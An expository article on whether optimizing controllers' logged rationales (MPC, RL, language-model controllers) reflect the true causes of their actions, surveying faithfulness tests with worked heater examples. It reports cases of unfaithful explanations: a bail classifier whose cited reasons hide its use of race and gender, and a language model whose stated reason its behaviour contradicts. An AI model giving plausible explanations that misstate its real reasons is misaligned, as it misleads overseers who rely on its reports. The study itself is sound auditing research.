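# Whether the Logged Reasons of Optimizing Controllers Reflect the Causes of Their Actions

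## Controllers, their records and what counts as a cause

An optimizing controller picks its actions by maximizing or minimizing a number, such as energy used or reward collected. Such controllers run heat pumps, greenhouses, chemical plants and robots. Two common designs are model-predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). MPC forecasts how a system will behave over some time horizon, solves for the best sequence of actions, applies the first and then repeats the process. RL trains a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, by trial and error with the aim of collecting as much reward as possible.

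Many of these systems now record a rationale along with the action, which is a statement in words, numbers or pictures of why the action came about. An operator may read it to decide whether to override the machine, and an investigator may read it after an accident. Both depend on a link between the statement and what produced the action. The strength of that link depends a good deal on how the controller works and where the statement came from.

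### Two routes to an action

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) used both designs to control the same simulated house, a single-zone building of 192 square metres in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets how hard the compressor works, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep the room inside a comfort band while using little electricity.

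The MPC version starts each step with an estimate of five temperatures, including those of the room, walls and floor. It also receives a 24-hour forecast of the weather and the heat occupants give off. A set of equations predicts how any schedule of compressor settings would affect the five temperatures over the next 96 quarter-hours. A solver searches for the schedule that minimizes electricity plus a penalty for each degree outside the band. The controller applies the first setting, discards the other 95 and repeats the process 15 minutes later.

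The RL version receives 27 numbers: the distance to each comfort limit, the time of day and week, the previous setting, and forecasts of outdoor temperature, sunshine and the limits themselves at a few points up to 12 hours ahead. A network with two layers of 256 units turns these numbers into a compressor setting. It does not compare alternative schedules or output a predicted room temperature. An algorithm traded off electricity against comfort during training, when it adjusted the network's weights (about 73,000 in a network of this shape) over 1.2 million simulated steps. After training, the reward formula plays no part in choosing an action.

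An MPC and an RL policy can look nearly the same from the outside. Liebeskind and colleagues found that the MPC and two RL algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use at the largest comfort penalty in their main comparison. But an auditor who wants to know why the compressor came on at four in the morning can inspect the MPC's written cost, model, forecast and limits, edit any of them and solve the problem again. The RL policy has only its trained weights. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy as a parameterized function of the state, and no single parameter in it stands for "comfort" or "tonight's frost".

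The advantage of MPC has limits. Its written problem describes a model of the building, so the comfort limits hold in the real building only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate. Solvers also stop early. The one in the Brussels house stops once it is within 1% of the optimum or after two seconds, and on harder, nonlinear problems a solver may return a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Engineers can also replace the physical model with a neural network, and Reiter and colleagues note that the predicted states may then no longer mean anything to a reader.

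An auditor needs to know whether a controller solves a written problem at the moment it acts, and the label "MPC" or "RL" is not enough to tell. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran one controller of each type for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, and they call the boundary between MPC and model-based RL blurry. Their RL controller learned a physics-informed model of the house and then used it inside an MPC-like planning structure, so it too had a written problem that someone could inspect.

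Even then, a single action can puzzle operators. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) describes a greenhouse that must stay below 25 °C. The controller turns on the cooling at 22 °C, when nothing the operator can measure indicates a need for it. It does so because forecast sunshine would otherwise raise the temperature to 28 °C three time steps later. All the information is in the optimization problem, but somebody still has to extract it and put it in a form the operator can use.

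### Where a record comes from

Some records consist of values that the controller computed while choosing the action. Along with the schedule, an MPC solver can return the predicted temperatures, the active constraints (the limits that the optimal plan reaches) and a multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the cost would fall if that limit were loosened. A small decision-tree policy offers a similar record, because the branches it followed are the computation that led to the action.

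Explanations of a neural policy usually come from a second method applied afterwards. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) approximates trained building-energy policies with decision trees, and also ablates (removes) input features to find out which ones matter. Such a tree is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the policy in a form people can read. Even if it imitates the policy very well, it had no part in choosing the action.

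*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) separates intrinsic explanations, where the model is built to be readable, from post-hoc ones, which a second, simpler model supplies after training. It found that most methods mimic and simplify a complex model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and reports that researchers still have no agreed way of sorting them. It counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees.

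The chain of thought that a language model writes before acting fits neither heading well. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) had language models run the ventilation and cooling of a simulated four-zone building. Every five minutes the model received temperatures and carbon dioxide levels as text, wrote out its reasoning and returned settings for seven dampers, valves and fans. How much of the reasoning an auditor gets depends on the supplier. The researchers could log the full text of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights are public, but the hosted GPT-5 gave them only a summary, which puts one more step between the record and the action.

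A language model produces each word from the words before it, so its reasoning can influence a command only if it is written before the command. The order is easy to overlook when both arrive in one reply. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models heat and ventilate a small box. At each one-minute step, the model returned a heater setting, a fan command and an explanation together. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not be faithful to the process that led to the output. Even when the reasoning comes first, its position alone does not show that it influenced the command.

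### Cause and intervention

In the sense that matters to an auditor, a cause of an action is a factor that would have changed the action if it alone had been different. David Lewis similarly thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes his 1973 theory in detail.

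Watching a system run is often not enough to find such factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before storms because low air pressure produces both the reading and the storm. Moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm, which shows that the reading does not cause it. The same problem arises in a controller's log, where outdoor temperature, hour of the day and electricity price tend to move together. A heater that responds to only one of them will seem to respond to all three.

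An intervention is therefore necessary. It deliberately changes one factor, in the input, the rationale or the network, to find out whether the action changes. The change must be "surgical", in the encyclopedia's word, which means that it alone sets the factor's value, leaves the action's other causes unchanged, and affects the action only through that factor. Opening a window to test whether a controller responds to room temperature fails the last condition, because the open window also increases the heat loss that the controller must make up. Editing only the temperature value that the controller receives comes much closer to meeting the definition.

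### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example of plausibility alone is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing ties that text to the decision. The paper also describes a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because it gives the judge a reason to stop questioning the prediction.

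A controller's rationale is faithful if it identifies what produced the action. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) similarly reformulates faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. A rationale can be faithful even when the controller was wrong. Shioda and colleagues examined the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b and found its predictions of the next temperature and carbon dioxide level unreliable. If a wrong prediction led the model to open a damper, a log that reports the prediction is faithful, and it is useful to whoever has to fix the controller.

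A record can also be causally accurate and still mislead. In the second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg study models built in two parts, one that selects words from a text and another that classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words look like a perfect rationale because the classifier receives nothing else, but their positions can also carry information about the verdict that no reader would think to look for. When Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on only the positions, it correctly predicted one such model's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They do not take this as proof that the classifier used the positions, only as a sign that nothing prevented it from doing so. Readers of control logs also supply meaning of their own. They may take "Comfort limit active" to mean that the heater is protecting somebody, when the limit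 may be a default setting in an empty house.

### A heater with two hours to plan

An example shows how these definitions apply to a decision. A room is at 19 degrees and must not fall below 18. It is forecast to lose 0.5 degrees in the first hour and 2.5 in the second. The heater can add at most 1.5 degrees an hour, and each degree of heating costs 2 in the first hour and 1 in the second. An MPC controller must choose *a*, the degrees of heating to add now, and *b*, the degrees to add in the second hour.

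After one hour the room will be at 18.5 + *a*, which is warm enough even with no heating. After two hours it will be at 16 + *a* + *b*, so the two amounts must add up to at least 2. Heat costs half as much in the second hour, so the controller buys as much then as the heater can deliver, which is 1.5. The optimal plan is therefore to heat by the remaining 0.5 in the first hour and by 1.5 in the second, at a cost of 2.5. Heating by 1 in each hour would also keep the room warm, but it would cost 3.

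Suppose the log lists one reason for heating now. The auditor can test each candidate reason by changing the factor it refers to, keeping the other factors fixed, and solving the optimization problem again.

| Reason in the log | Change made | Heat now | Heat later |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original problem) | none | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Power is cheap now" | present price raised from 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
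| "The room would be too cold within the hour" | limit for the first hour lowered from 18 to 17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "A cold second hour is coming" | second-hour loss cut from 2.5 to 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "The heater cannot do it all later" | heater limit raised from 1.5 to 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "The room is not warm enough to wait" | present temperature raised from 19 to 20 | 0 | 1.0 |

The entry "Power is cheap now" is false, since power now costs twice what it will cost in an hour, and doubling the present price again does not change the controller's action. Readers would probably accept this entry most easily, because predictive controllers do heat ahead of time while power is cheap. The entry about the first hour also fails. The forecast, the heater's limit and the present temperature all pass, because a change in any one of them stops the heating now.

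In the failed price test, raising the present price has no effect, but cutting it below 1 would make the first hour the cheaper one and change the plan to 1.5 now and 0.5 later. According to *Causation and Manipulability*, a factor is causally linked to an outcome if some change in the factor changes the outcome, so the present price does influence the plan. It explains why the controller heats by only half a degree. It does not explain why the controller heats at all, because no price, however high, would bring the amount below 0.5. An auditor has to decide which of these two facts the log entry is supposed to explain before testing it.

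The answer also depends on how the engineers wrote the problem. The 18-degree limit here is absolute, but comfort limits are often soft. Suppose this one were soft, with a penalty of 3 for each degree of shortfall at the end of the second hour. At a present price of 2, the controller would still heat by 0.5 now, because heating costs less than the penalty. At a price of 4, it would let the room drop to 17.5. The present price would then be a cause of the room being heated at all, even though every temperature and forecast is the same as before.

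Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the building has a backup timer that adds half a degree in the first hour whenever the optimizer adds none. With a milder forecast, the timer would have produced the same heating, even though the actual forecast led the optimizer to heat. Philosophers call this preemption, and it is a standard difficulty for the simple test of what would have happened otherwise. A reason that passes the test has good support, but one that fails may still have been the cause if a backup would have produced the same action.

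These tests are easy because the auditor can edit the optimization problem directly. With an RL policy trained on the same room, taking the temperature, the forecast and the prices as inputs, the auditor could still supply a milder forecast and watch the output. The heater's limit would be harder to test because it is not an input. It shaped the policy during training, and its influence is now spread through the weights. To see how the policy would act with a stronger heater, someone would have to retrain it, which would produce a different policy.

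In the MPC case, three reasons passed, and they are compatible. The heating now equals what the room needs over the two hours minus what the heater can deliver in the second hour: 18 + 0.5 + 2.5 − 19 − 1.5 = 0.5. Every term affects the result, so the limit of 18 degrees and the first hour's loss are causes as well as the forecast. A log that gives only the forecast is incomplete but not false. Jacovi and Goldberg expect explanations in general to be incomplete in a similar way, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same view.

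How much the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether the controller malfunctioned needs only "a cold second hour is coming". A building manager who wants a smaller bill would find the entry about the heater more useful, because a stronger heater would have reduced the cost from 2.5 to 2.

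## How a stated reason can be tested

Neural policies and language models have no written optimization problem that an auditor can edit and solve again, so researchers test their stated reasons in other ways. Six kinds of test recur in the literature. Some give evidence about what caused the action, while others measure only how well an explanation predicts behaviour or how convincing people find it.

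### Changing the factor that the reason cites

The most direct test is the one from the heater example, applied only to the controller's input. If a log entry reads "heating because the forecast is cold", the auditor substitutes a milder forecast and runs the controller again:

effect of the factor = action with the original input − action with the edited input

If changing the stated factor does not change the action, that counts against the entry. One such result is not conclusive, because a different change to the same factor may still alter the action, as with the present price in the heater example. A clear effect supports the entry if the action moves in the direction the entry implies. A policy that heats more when the forecast gets milder is responding to the forecast, but not for the stated reason.

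The test can be automated. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests them by editing the controller's input, and marks each as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

Changing factors that the explanation doesn't mention can also reveal causes it omitted. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how much a language model's answer depends on each concept in the question, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. It defines faithfulness as the alignment between these two measures. An explanation therefore scores badly if it cites a concept that has no effect or omits one that has a large effect.

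### Editing the reason

If a controller writes its reason before acting, the auditor can keep the input fixed and rewrite the text. "The truck is blocking the left side" becomes "the truck is blocking the right side", and the controller continues from the altered sentence to a new action. The difficulty is that a language model may react to any change of wording, including one that leaves the meaning intact. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

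effect of meaning = distance(action after the edit, original action) − distance(action after a paraphrase, original action)

For a car, the distance is the average gap between two planned paths, and for a heater it could be the difference between two settings. If reversing the reason changes the heater's setting by 0.30 and paraphrasing it changes the setting by 0.25, only 0.05 of the 0.30 is due to the change in meaning.

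A result near zero suggests that the content of the text does not affect the action, although the presence of text still may. In two of the four driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested, meaningless filler shifted the path more than a reversed decision did. In other controllers, the content does affect the action. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a robot policy a corrupted instruction but supplied the reasoning it writes for the clean one. The policy recovered 47.8 percentage points of its lost success rate.

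*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. When about 90% of the reasoning was copied over, the agent preferred the action that reasoning supported in 68.9% of 396 pairs. In 396 control pairs, where the prompt and reasoning pointed to the same action, the figure was 98.5%. The reasoning strongly influenced the agent's preference, but the prompt evidently still had some influence.

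### The mediator condition

A written reason accounts for the whole decision only if the input has no other route to the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn this into a formal condition. For a reason written in one step, let *o* be what the controller observes, *z* the reason and *a* the action. The reason is a mediator if, for any replacement text *z′*,

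P(*a* | do(*z* = *z′*), *o*) = P(*a* | *z′*)

The "do" means that somebody has overwritten the reason, so the controller did not write it in response to *o*. The left side gives the probability of each action after the overwriting, given the observation. The right side omits the observation, so the two sides are equal only if the observation has no further effect on the action. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera image shows.

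Few controllers could meet this condition literally. "Turn right" does not give the kerb's position, so a driving model still needs the image to place its wheels. Foutter and colleagues call their version a strong assumption and consider it impractical to train for directly. They train instead for consistency, meaning that the observation, reasoning and action all agree with one another.

Consistency between the text and the action is necessary for mediation. If the action came from the text alone, a controller that understood its own text would not write "turn right" and then turn left. But consistency is not sufficient, because the observation can produce the text and the action separately. For example, a red light might cause a network to write "stopping for the red light" and, by another route, to brake. The text and the braking would always agree, but the car would still stop if the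 text were changed to say the opposite.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, measured how far apart the two properties can be. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule leads from the written steps to the answer, such as adding up the points on a marking sheet. They checked whether each model's answer followed from its own steps, then edited the steps and checked again:

consistency = share of cases in which the answer follows from the model's own steps

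strong consistency = share of cases in which this holds and the new answer also follows from the edited steps

On three of the four datasets, strong consistency across 12 language models averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the less strict score. Some of this drop is unavoidable because strong consistency requires two successes instead of one. The results of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, are harder to explain this way. When it traced a short computer program, its answer followed from its own trace 74% of the time but from an edited trace only 17%. When it graded chemistry answers, both figures were 83%.

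The models probably did not need the trace, because the program and its input are enough to work out the output. Ignoring a corrupted trace is sensible if the aim is to get the right answer, but then the answer does not depend on the trace. The gap largely disappeared when Somov and colleagues had the models pass their steps to an external tool that computed the answer. An engineer can therefore make the written reason a mediator by giving the component that acts no other input.

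### Predicting unseen actions

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict what the controller will do in other cases. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, count only the cases in which the explanation implies some answer:

precision = correct predictions ÷ cases in which the explanation supports a prediction

A stated reason's precision is the share of its predictions that are right, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it supports a prediction. The two should be reported separately. For example, "It always heats when the outdoor temperature is below 5 °C" supports no prediction for mild days. If it supports a prediction in 10 of 50 unseen cases and 9 of those predictions are right, its precision is 90% and its coverage is 20%.

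On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Readers could make a prediction for only a little over half of the questions. To check that the measure could detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

High precision may still owe little to the explanation. Anyone who knows that heaters run in cold weather will predict a heater fairly well without reading its log. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having the same predictors work with and without the explanation:

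normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 85% counts as a gain of 25%, because it is a quarter of the possible improvement. The gains for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information specific to that model.

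But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. It chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

### Deleting what the explanation calls important

In reinforcement learning, an explanation often takes the form of a list of important inputs or moments. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual check, which is to remove the listed items and let the policy run again:

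deletion score = reward with everything present − reward without the listed items

A large loss of reward after removing the inputs listed as important in an explanation supports that explanation. Reward should fall only slightly when the inputs listed as unimportant are removed instead. Scores are comparable only if the same number of inputs is removed each time, because deleting half of them would harm almost any policy.

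Reward and action can come apart, however. Without the electricity price, a policy might heat an hour later at the same total cost. The price would then be a cause of the timing even though its deletion score is zero. For a single decision, it is better to measure how strongly the model favours the chosen action. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two measures of this kind, which come from research on text classifiers:

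comprehensiveness = score with all inputs − score without the named inputs

sufficiency = score with all inputs − score with only the named inputs

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because removing the named inputs weakens support for the choice, and low on the sufficiency measure, because those inputs can support the choice by themselves.

### Agreement between a policy and its copy

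With a surrogate, the simplest measure is how often it acts like the original:

agreement = states in which the copy and the policy choose the same action ÷ states tested

Many papers call this fidelity. A high value is good evidence that the copy will predict the policy in similar states, but the copy may use different variables from the policy.

In an invented example, a policy heats a house whenever the outdoor temperature is below 5 °C. An engineer fits a one-line copy of the policy, "heat at night", to its log and tests the copy on 100 ordinary states.

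| Kind of state | Number in the log | Policy | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 48 | heats | heats |
| Mild day | 47 | off | off |
| Cold day | 3 | heats | off |
| Mild night | 2 | off | heats |

The copy agrees with the policy in 95 of 100 states, although the policy does not use the time of day. The engineer can separate the two variables by building a new set with 25 states of each kind. Agreement then falls to 50%, the level expected by chance. It would be zero during a spell of frosty days and mild nights.

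Two runs of the policy are enough to find the real cause. The engineer starts from a cold night and changes the clock to noon, and the policy keeps heating. The engineer then sets the clock back to night and raises the outdoor temperature to 10 °C, and the policy stops heating. The log also hints at this cause, because the five states where the copy and the policy disagree are all cold days or mild nights. A person who used the copy to predict the policy would be right in the same 95 states, so simulatability has the same weakness unless the test cases vary time and temperature separately.

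Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even perfect agreement can mislead in this way. They also built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and an explanation that instead cited features such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when shown this explanation as when shown its actual rules.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns of the opposite error, in which race is important in an explanatory model even though the original model does not rely on it. The few disagreements between the two models may also matter for predictive accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple copies could closely match a neural network and still miss its predictive gains over simpler models.

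### Grading by readers

The cheapest test is to have people or a language model rate the explanation:

average grade = sum of the ratings ÷ number of ratings

Some studies of reinforcement learning measure plausibility separately from other qualities of an explanation. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tested simulatability by giving participants simplified versions of policies that play Atari games and asking them to work out the agent's next action. In a separate task, participants watched clips of play and rated their trust from 1 to 5. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) also ran user studies alongside tests of whether their explanations matched the policy.

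Plausibility and precision should be judged separately, because an explanation's plausibility barely predicts its precision. Chen and colleagues measured the precision of a set of explanations, then asked people to rate how plausible they were. The ratings and the precision had a correlation of 0.012. Careless rating cannot explain this, since different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388. In Kim and colleagues' game benchmark, explanations from an ordinary language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness.

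### Unnatural inputs

Tests that edit or delete inputs can create situations the controller would never encounter. Deleting an outdoor temperature usually means replacing it with another number, and if that number is zero, the input indicates freezing weather. Other edits combine bright sunshine with a midnight clock time. A neural policy was not trained on such inputs, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally decides.

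Manalu and colleagues ran into this problem when they erased objects from camera images. They discarded any scene that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method produced medically inconsistent patients, so they avoid artificial edits and compare real records that differ in at most two features. For a controller, this approach limits the auditor to states in the log. Only five of the 100 states in the invented log separate cold from night, and a real log may have none. The auditor then has to choose between realistic inputs in which the causes occur together and artificial inputs that separate them.

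### Backup causes

A factor can also fail a test because another one takes over when it is removed, like the backup timer in the earlier heater example. Suppose a policy gives heating a score of 0.8 if either of two room sensors reads cold, and adds 0.2 at night. On a night when both sensors read cold, the score is 1. Deleting either sensor's reading alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 0.8. Testing one factor at a time therefore makes the hour look like the only cause, even though deleting both readings together lowers the score to 0.2.

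Testing inputs in pairs helps, but takes many more runs. The policy for the house in Brussels has 27 inputs and so 351 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two factors. It takes fewer runs to find the likely backups first, from the wiring diagram or the code, and disable them during the test.

### Different meanings of "faithfulness"

The two-sensor policy also shows how two accepted measures can contradict each other. By comprehensiveness, "it is night" is a better explanation than "the first sensor reads cold", because deleting the hour lowers the score by 0.2 and deleting the sensor does not change it. By sufficiency, the sensor reading is the better explanation, because the sensor alone gives a score of 0.8 and the hour alone gives only 0.2.

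Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such measures and prove that some of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their view, each measure tests one of the claims an explanation can make, for example that the decision depends on a factor or that the factor is enough to support it. Which claim matters, and therefore which measure to use, depends on the explanation's purpose. An accident investigator who wants to know whether a repaired sensor would have prevented the heating needs a measure that tests dependence.

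Papers define "faithfulness" differently, so a reader cannot compare their scores without checking the formulas. Kim and colleagues measure the share of an explanation's predictions that come true when the policy runs, while Cheng and colleagues measure the reward lost through deletion. Foutter and colleagues report that their training improved faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two alternatives, but their score measures consistency, and they themselves argue that consistency cannot establish that the reasoning is a mediator.

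*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests the measures of faithfulness themselves. It takes pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and one known to be unfaithful, and counts how often a measure scores the faithful one higher. This requires cases where the true reason is known beforehand, which the study creates by editing the models.

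## What a predictive controller's own optimization reveals

An MPC controller solves an explicit optimization problem every time it acts, so an auditor can examine the calculation that produced the action. But Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, point out that a solver can return a plan and guarantee that it is optimal without explaining why. Engineers have traditionally looked for an explanation in two by-products of the solution, the active constraints and their multipliers.

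### The problem the controller solves

At each step the controller solves a problem of this form:

minimize ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + ℓ(*x*₁, *u*₁) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *V*(*x*ₙ)

subject to

*x*₀ = the estimated present state

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *d*ₖ) for every step *k*

*g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *d*ₖ) ≤ 0 for every step *k*

Here *x*ₖ is the predicted state of the system *k* steps ahead, *u*ₖ is the action planned for that step, and *d*ₖ is the forecast of outside influences such as the weather. The horizon is *n* steps long. The stage cost ℓ scores each step, and the terminal cost *V* scores the state in which the plan ends. The function *f* models the system's dynamics. The function *g* represents the limits, with a positive value meaning a violation. The controller applies only the first planned action, *u*₀.

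In the heater example, the state is the room temperature, the action is the heating and the outside influence is the heat loss. The horizon is two hours and there is no terminal cost. Substituting the model into the limits leaves only the heating now, *a*, and the heating in the second hour, *b*:

minimize 2*a* + *b*

subject to 18.5 + *a* ≥ 18, 16 + *a* + *b* ≥ 18, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 1.5

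### Where multipliers come from

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe an optimal plan. Let *z* be all the planned actions together, *J*(*z*) the total cost, *g*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ 0 the *i*-th limit, and λᵢ that limit's multiplier. The gradient, written ∇, lists the rates at which a quantity changes as each planned action changes.

| Condition | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *g*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ 0 | Primal feasibility | The plan respects every limit |
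| λᵢ ≥ 0 | Dual feasibility | No multiplier is negative |
| λᵢ *g*ᵢ(*z*) = 0 | Complementary slackness | Either the multiplier is zero or the plan is exactly at the limit |
| ∇*J*(*z*) + Σ λᵢ ∇*g*ᵢ(*z*) = 0 | Stationarity | Any small change that would reduce the cost runs into a limit |

Complementary slackness means that only an active constraint can have a positive multiplier. If the plan stays below a limit, *g*ᵢ(*z*) is not zero, so λᵢ must be zero. An active constraint can also have a zero multiplier. If a controller minimizes (*x* − 3)² subject to *x* ≤ 3, the best plan is exactly at the limit, but it would be there without the limit too, so the multiplier is zero.

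Stationarity gives the multiplier its meaning as a rate. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives it by loosening one active limit from *g*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ 0 to *g*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ *e*. The best plan moves along with the limit, so *g*ᵢ rises as fast as *e* does:

∇*g*ᵢ · d*z*/d*e* = 1

If this is the only active limit, stationarity also gives ∇*J* = −λᵢ∇*g*ᵢ. The cost therefore changes at the rate

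d*J*/d*e* = ∇*J* · d*z*/d*e* = −λᵢ

In the heater's optimal plan, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, two limits are active. The room ends the second hour at exactly 18 degrees, and the heater runs at its maximum in that hour. Call their multipliers *t* (temperature) and *h* (heater). Stationarity gives one equation for each planned action:

for *a*: 2 − *t* = 0

for *b*: 1 − *t* + *h* = 0

So *t* is 2 and *h* is 1. Lowering the temperature limit by 0.1 degrees saves 0.1 degrees of heating in the first hour, when the price is 2, so the cost falls by 0.2. Raising the heater limit by 0.1 moves that much heating from the hour priced at 2 to the hour priced at 1, which saves 0.1.

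These rates hold only for small changes. Lowering the temperature limit by a whole degree saves 1.5 rather than the 2 the multiplier predicts, because after half a degree there is no first-hour heating left to cut. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that when strong duality holds, as it usually does in convex problems, loosening a limit never saves more than the multiplier predicts and tightening it never costs less. (In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted and costs no more than the same weighted average of their costs.)

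Whether a limit counts as active also depends on the numerical tolerance used. *Understanding Trade-offs in Stellarator Design with Multi-objective Optimization* (2023), a study of fusion devices, notes that a computed solution rarely meets a limit exactly, so it treats a limit as active if the solution comes within a small tolerance of it. Changing the tolerance can add a reason to a controller's log or remove one.

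### Sensitive costs and causes of actions

A multiplier measures a limit's effect on the cost of the whole plan, but an auditor usually wants to know about the first action. In the heater example, loosening either limit by 0.1 reduces the current heating by 0.1, even though one multiplier is twice the other. If the present price rises from 2 to 4, the multipliers rise to 4 and 3, but the plan stays the same.

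A limit can have a positive multiplier and no effect on the present action. Suppose the room starts at 20 degrees. The best plan is no heating now and 1 degree of heating later, and the second-hour temperature limit has a multiplier of 1. Moving that limit slightly changes the later heating and the cost, but the heater still stays off now, so the multiplier isn't the reason for the present setting.

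Ranking reasons by their multipliers is also difficult because the multipliers can have different units. Lee notes that a multiplier may be in dollars per kilowatt. Nobody can compare that directly with dollars per degree, and measuring temperature in tenths of a degree would make its multiplier ten times smaller.

### Shadow prices in chemical plants

The most developed use of multipliers as explanations comes from oil refining and petrochemicals. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, study two-stage controllers. A linear program, in which the cost and all limits are linear, finds the cheapest steady operating point, and a second stage moves the plant there. The program sets manipulated variables, such as steam flow, and must keep controlled variables, such as product purity, within limits. Staff may have to search large tables of numbers to learn why the program is cutting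 the feed rate. Operators who don't get a satisfactory answer sometimes switch off the whole controller.

At the optimum, the number of controlled variables held at a limit equals the number of manipulated variables still free to move. This gives a formula for the multipliers, which engineers in this industry call shadow prices:

shadow prices = prices of the free variables × inverse of their gain matrix

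The gain matrix records how far each controlled variable eventually moves when each manipulated variable moves by one unit. Multiplying out the formula gives each shadow price as a sum with one term per free variable. Siang and O'Connor treat each term as a separate contribution. In the heater example, the only free variable is the present heating, so the temperature limit's entire multiplier of 2 comes from the present price.

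In larger problems, several limits may depend mainly on the same variable. Siang and O'Connor illustrate this with two manipulated variables, M1 and M2, priced at 12.5 and 0.1, and two controlled variables, C1 and C2, both at their limits.

| | Contribution to C1's shadow price | Contribution to C2's shadow price | Scaled, C1 | Scaled, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −81.37 | 1.02 | −1 | −1 |
| M2 | 25.14 | 0.94 | 0.309 | −0.92 |

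In the scaled columns, the signs are corrected so that a negative number always means a contribution that lowers the cost, and each column is then divided by the size of its most negative entry. M1 is now the best match for both limits, so an assignment algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. It pairs M1 with C1 and M2 with C2, which totals −1.92, compared with −0.69 for the opposite pairing. An operator would read the result as "M1 is holding C1 at its limit, and M2 is holding C2".

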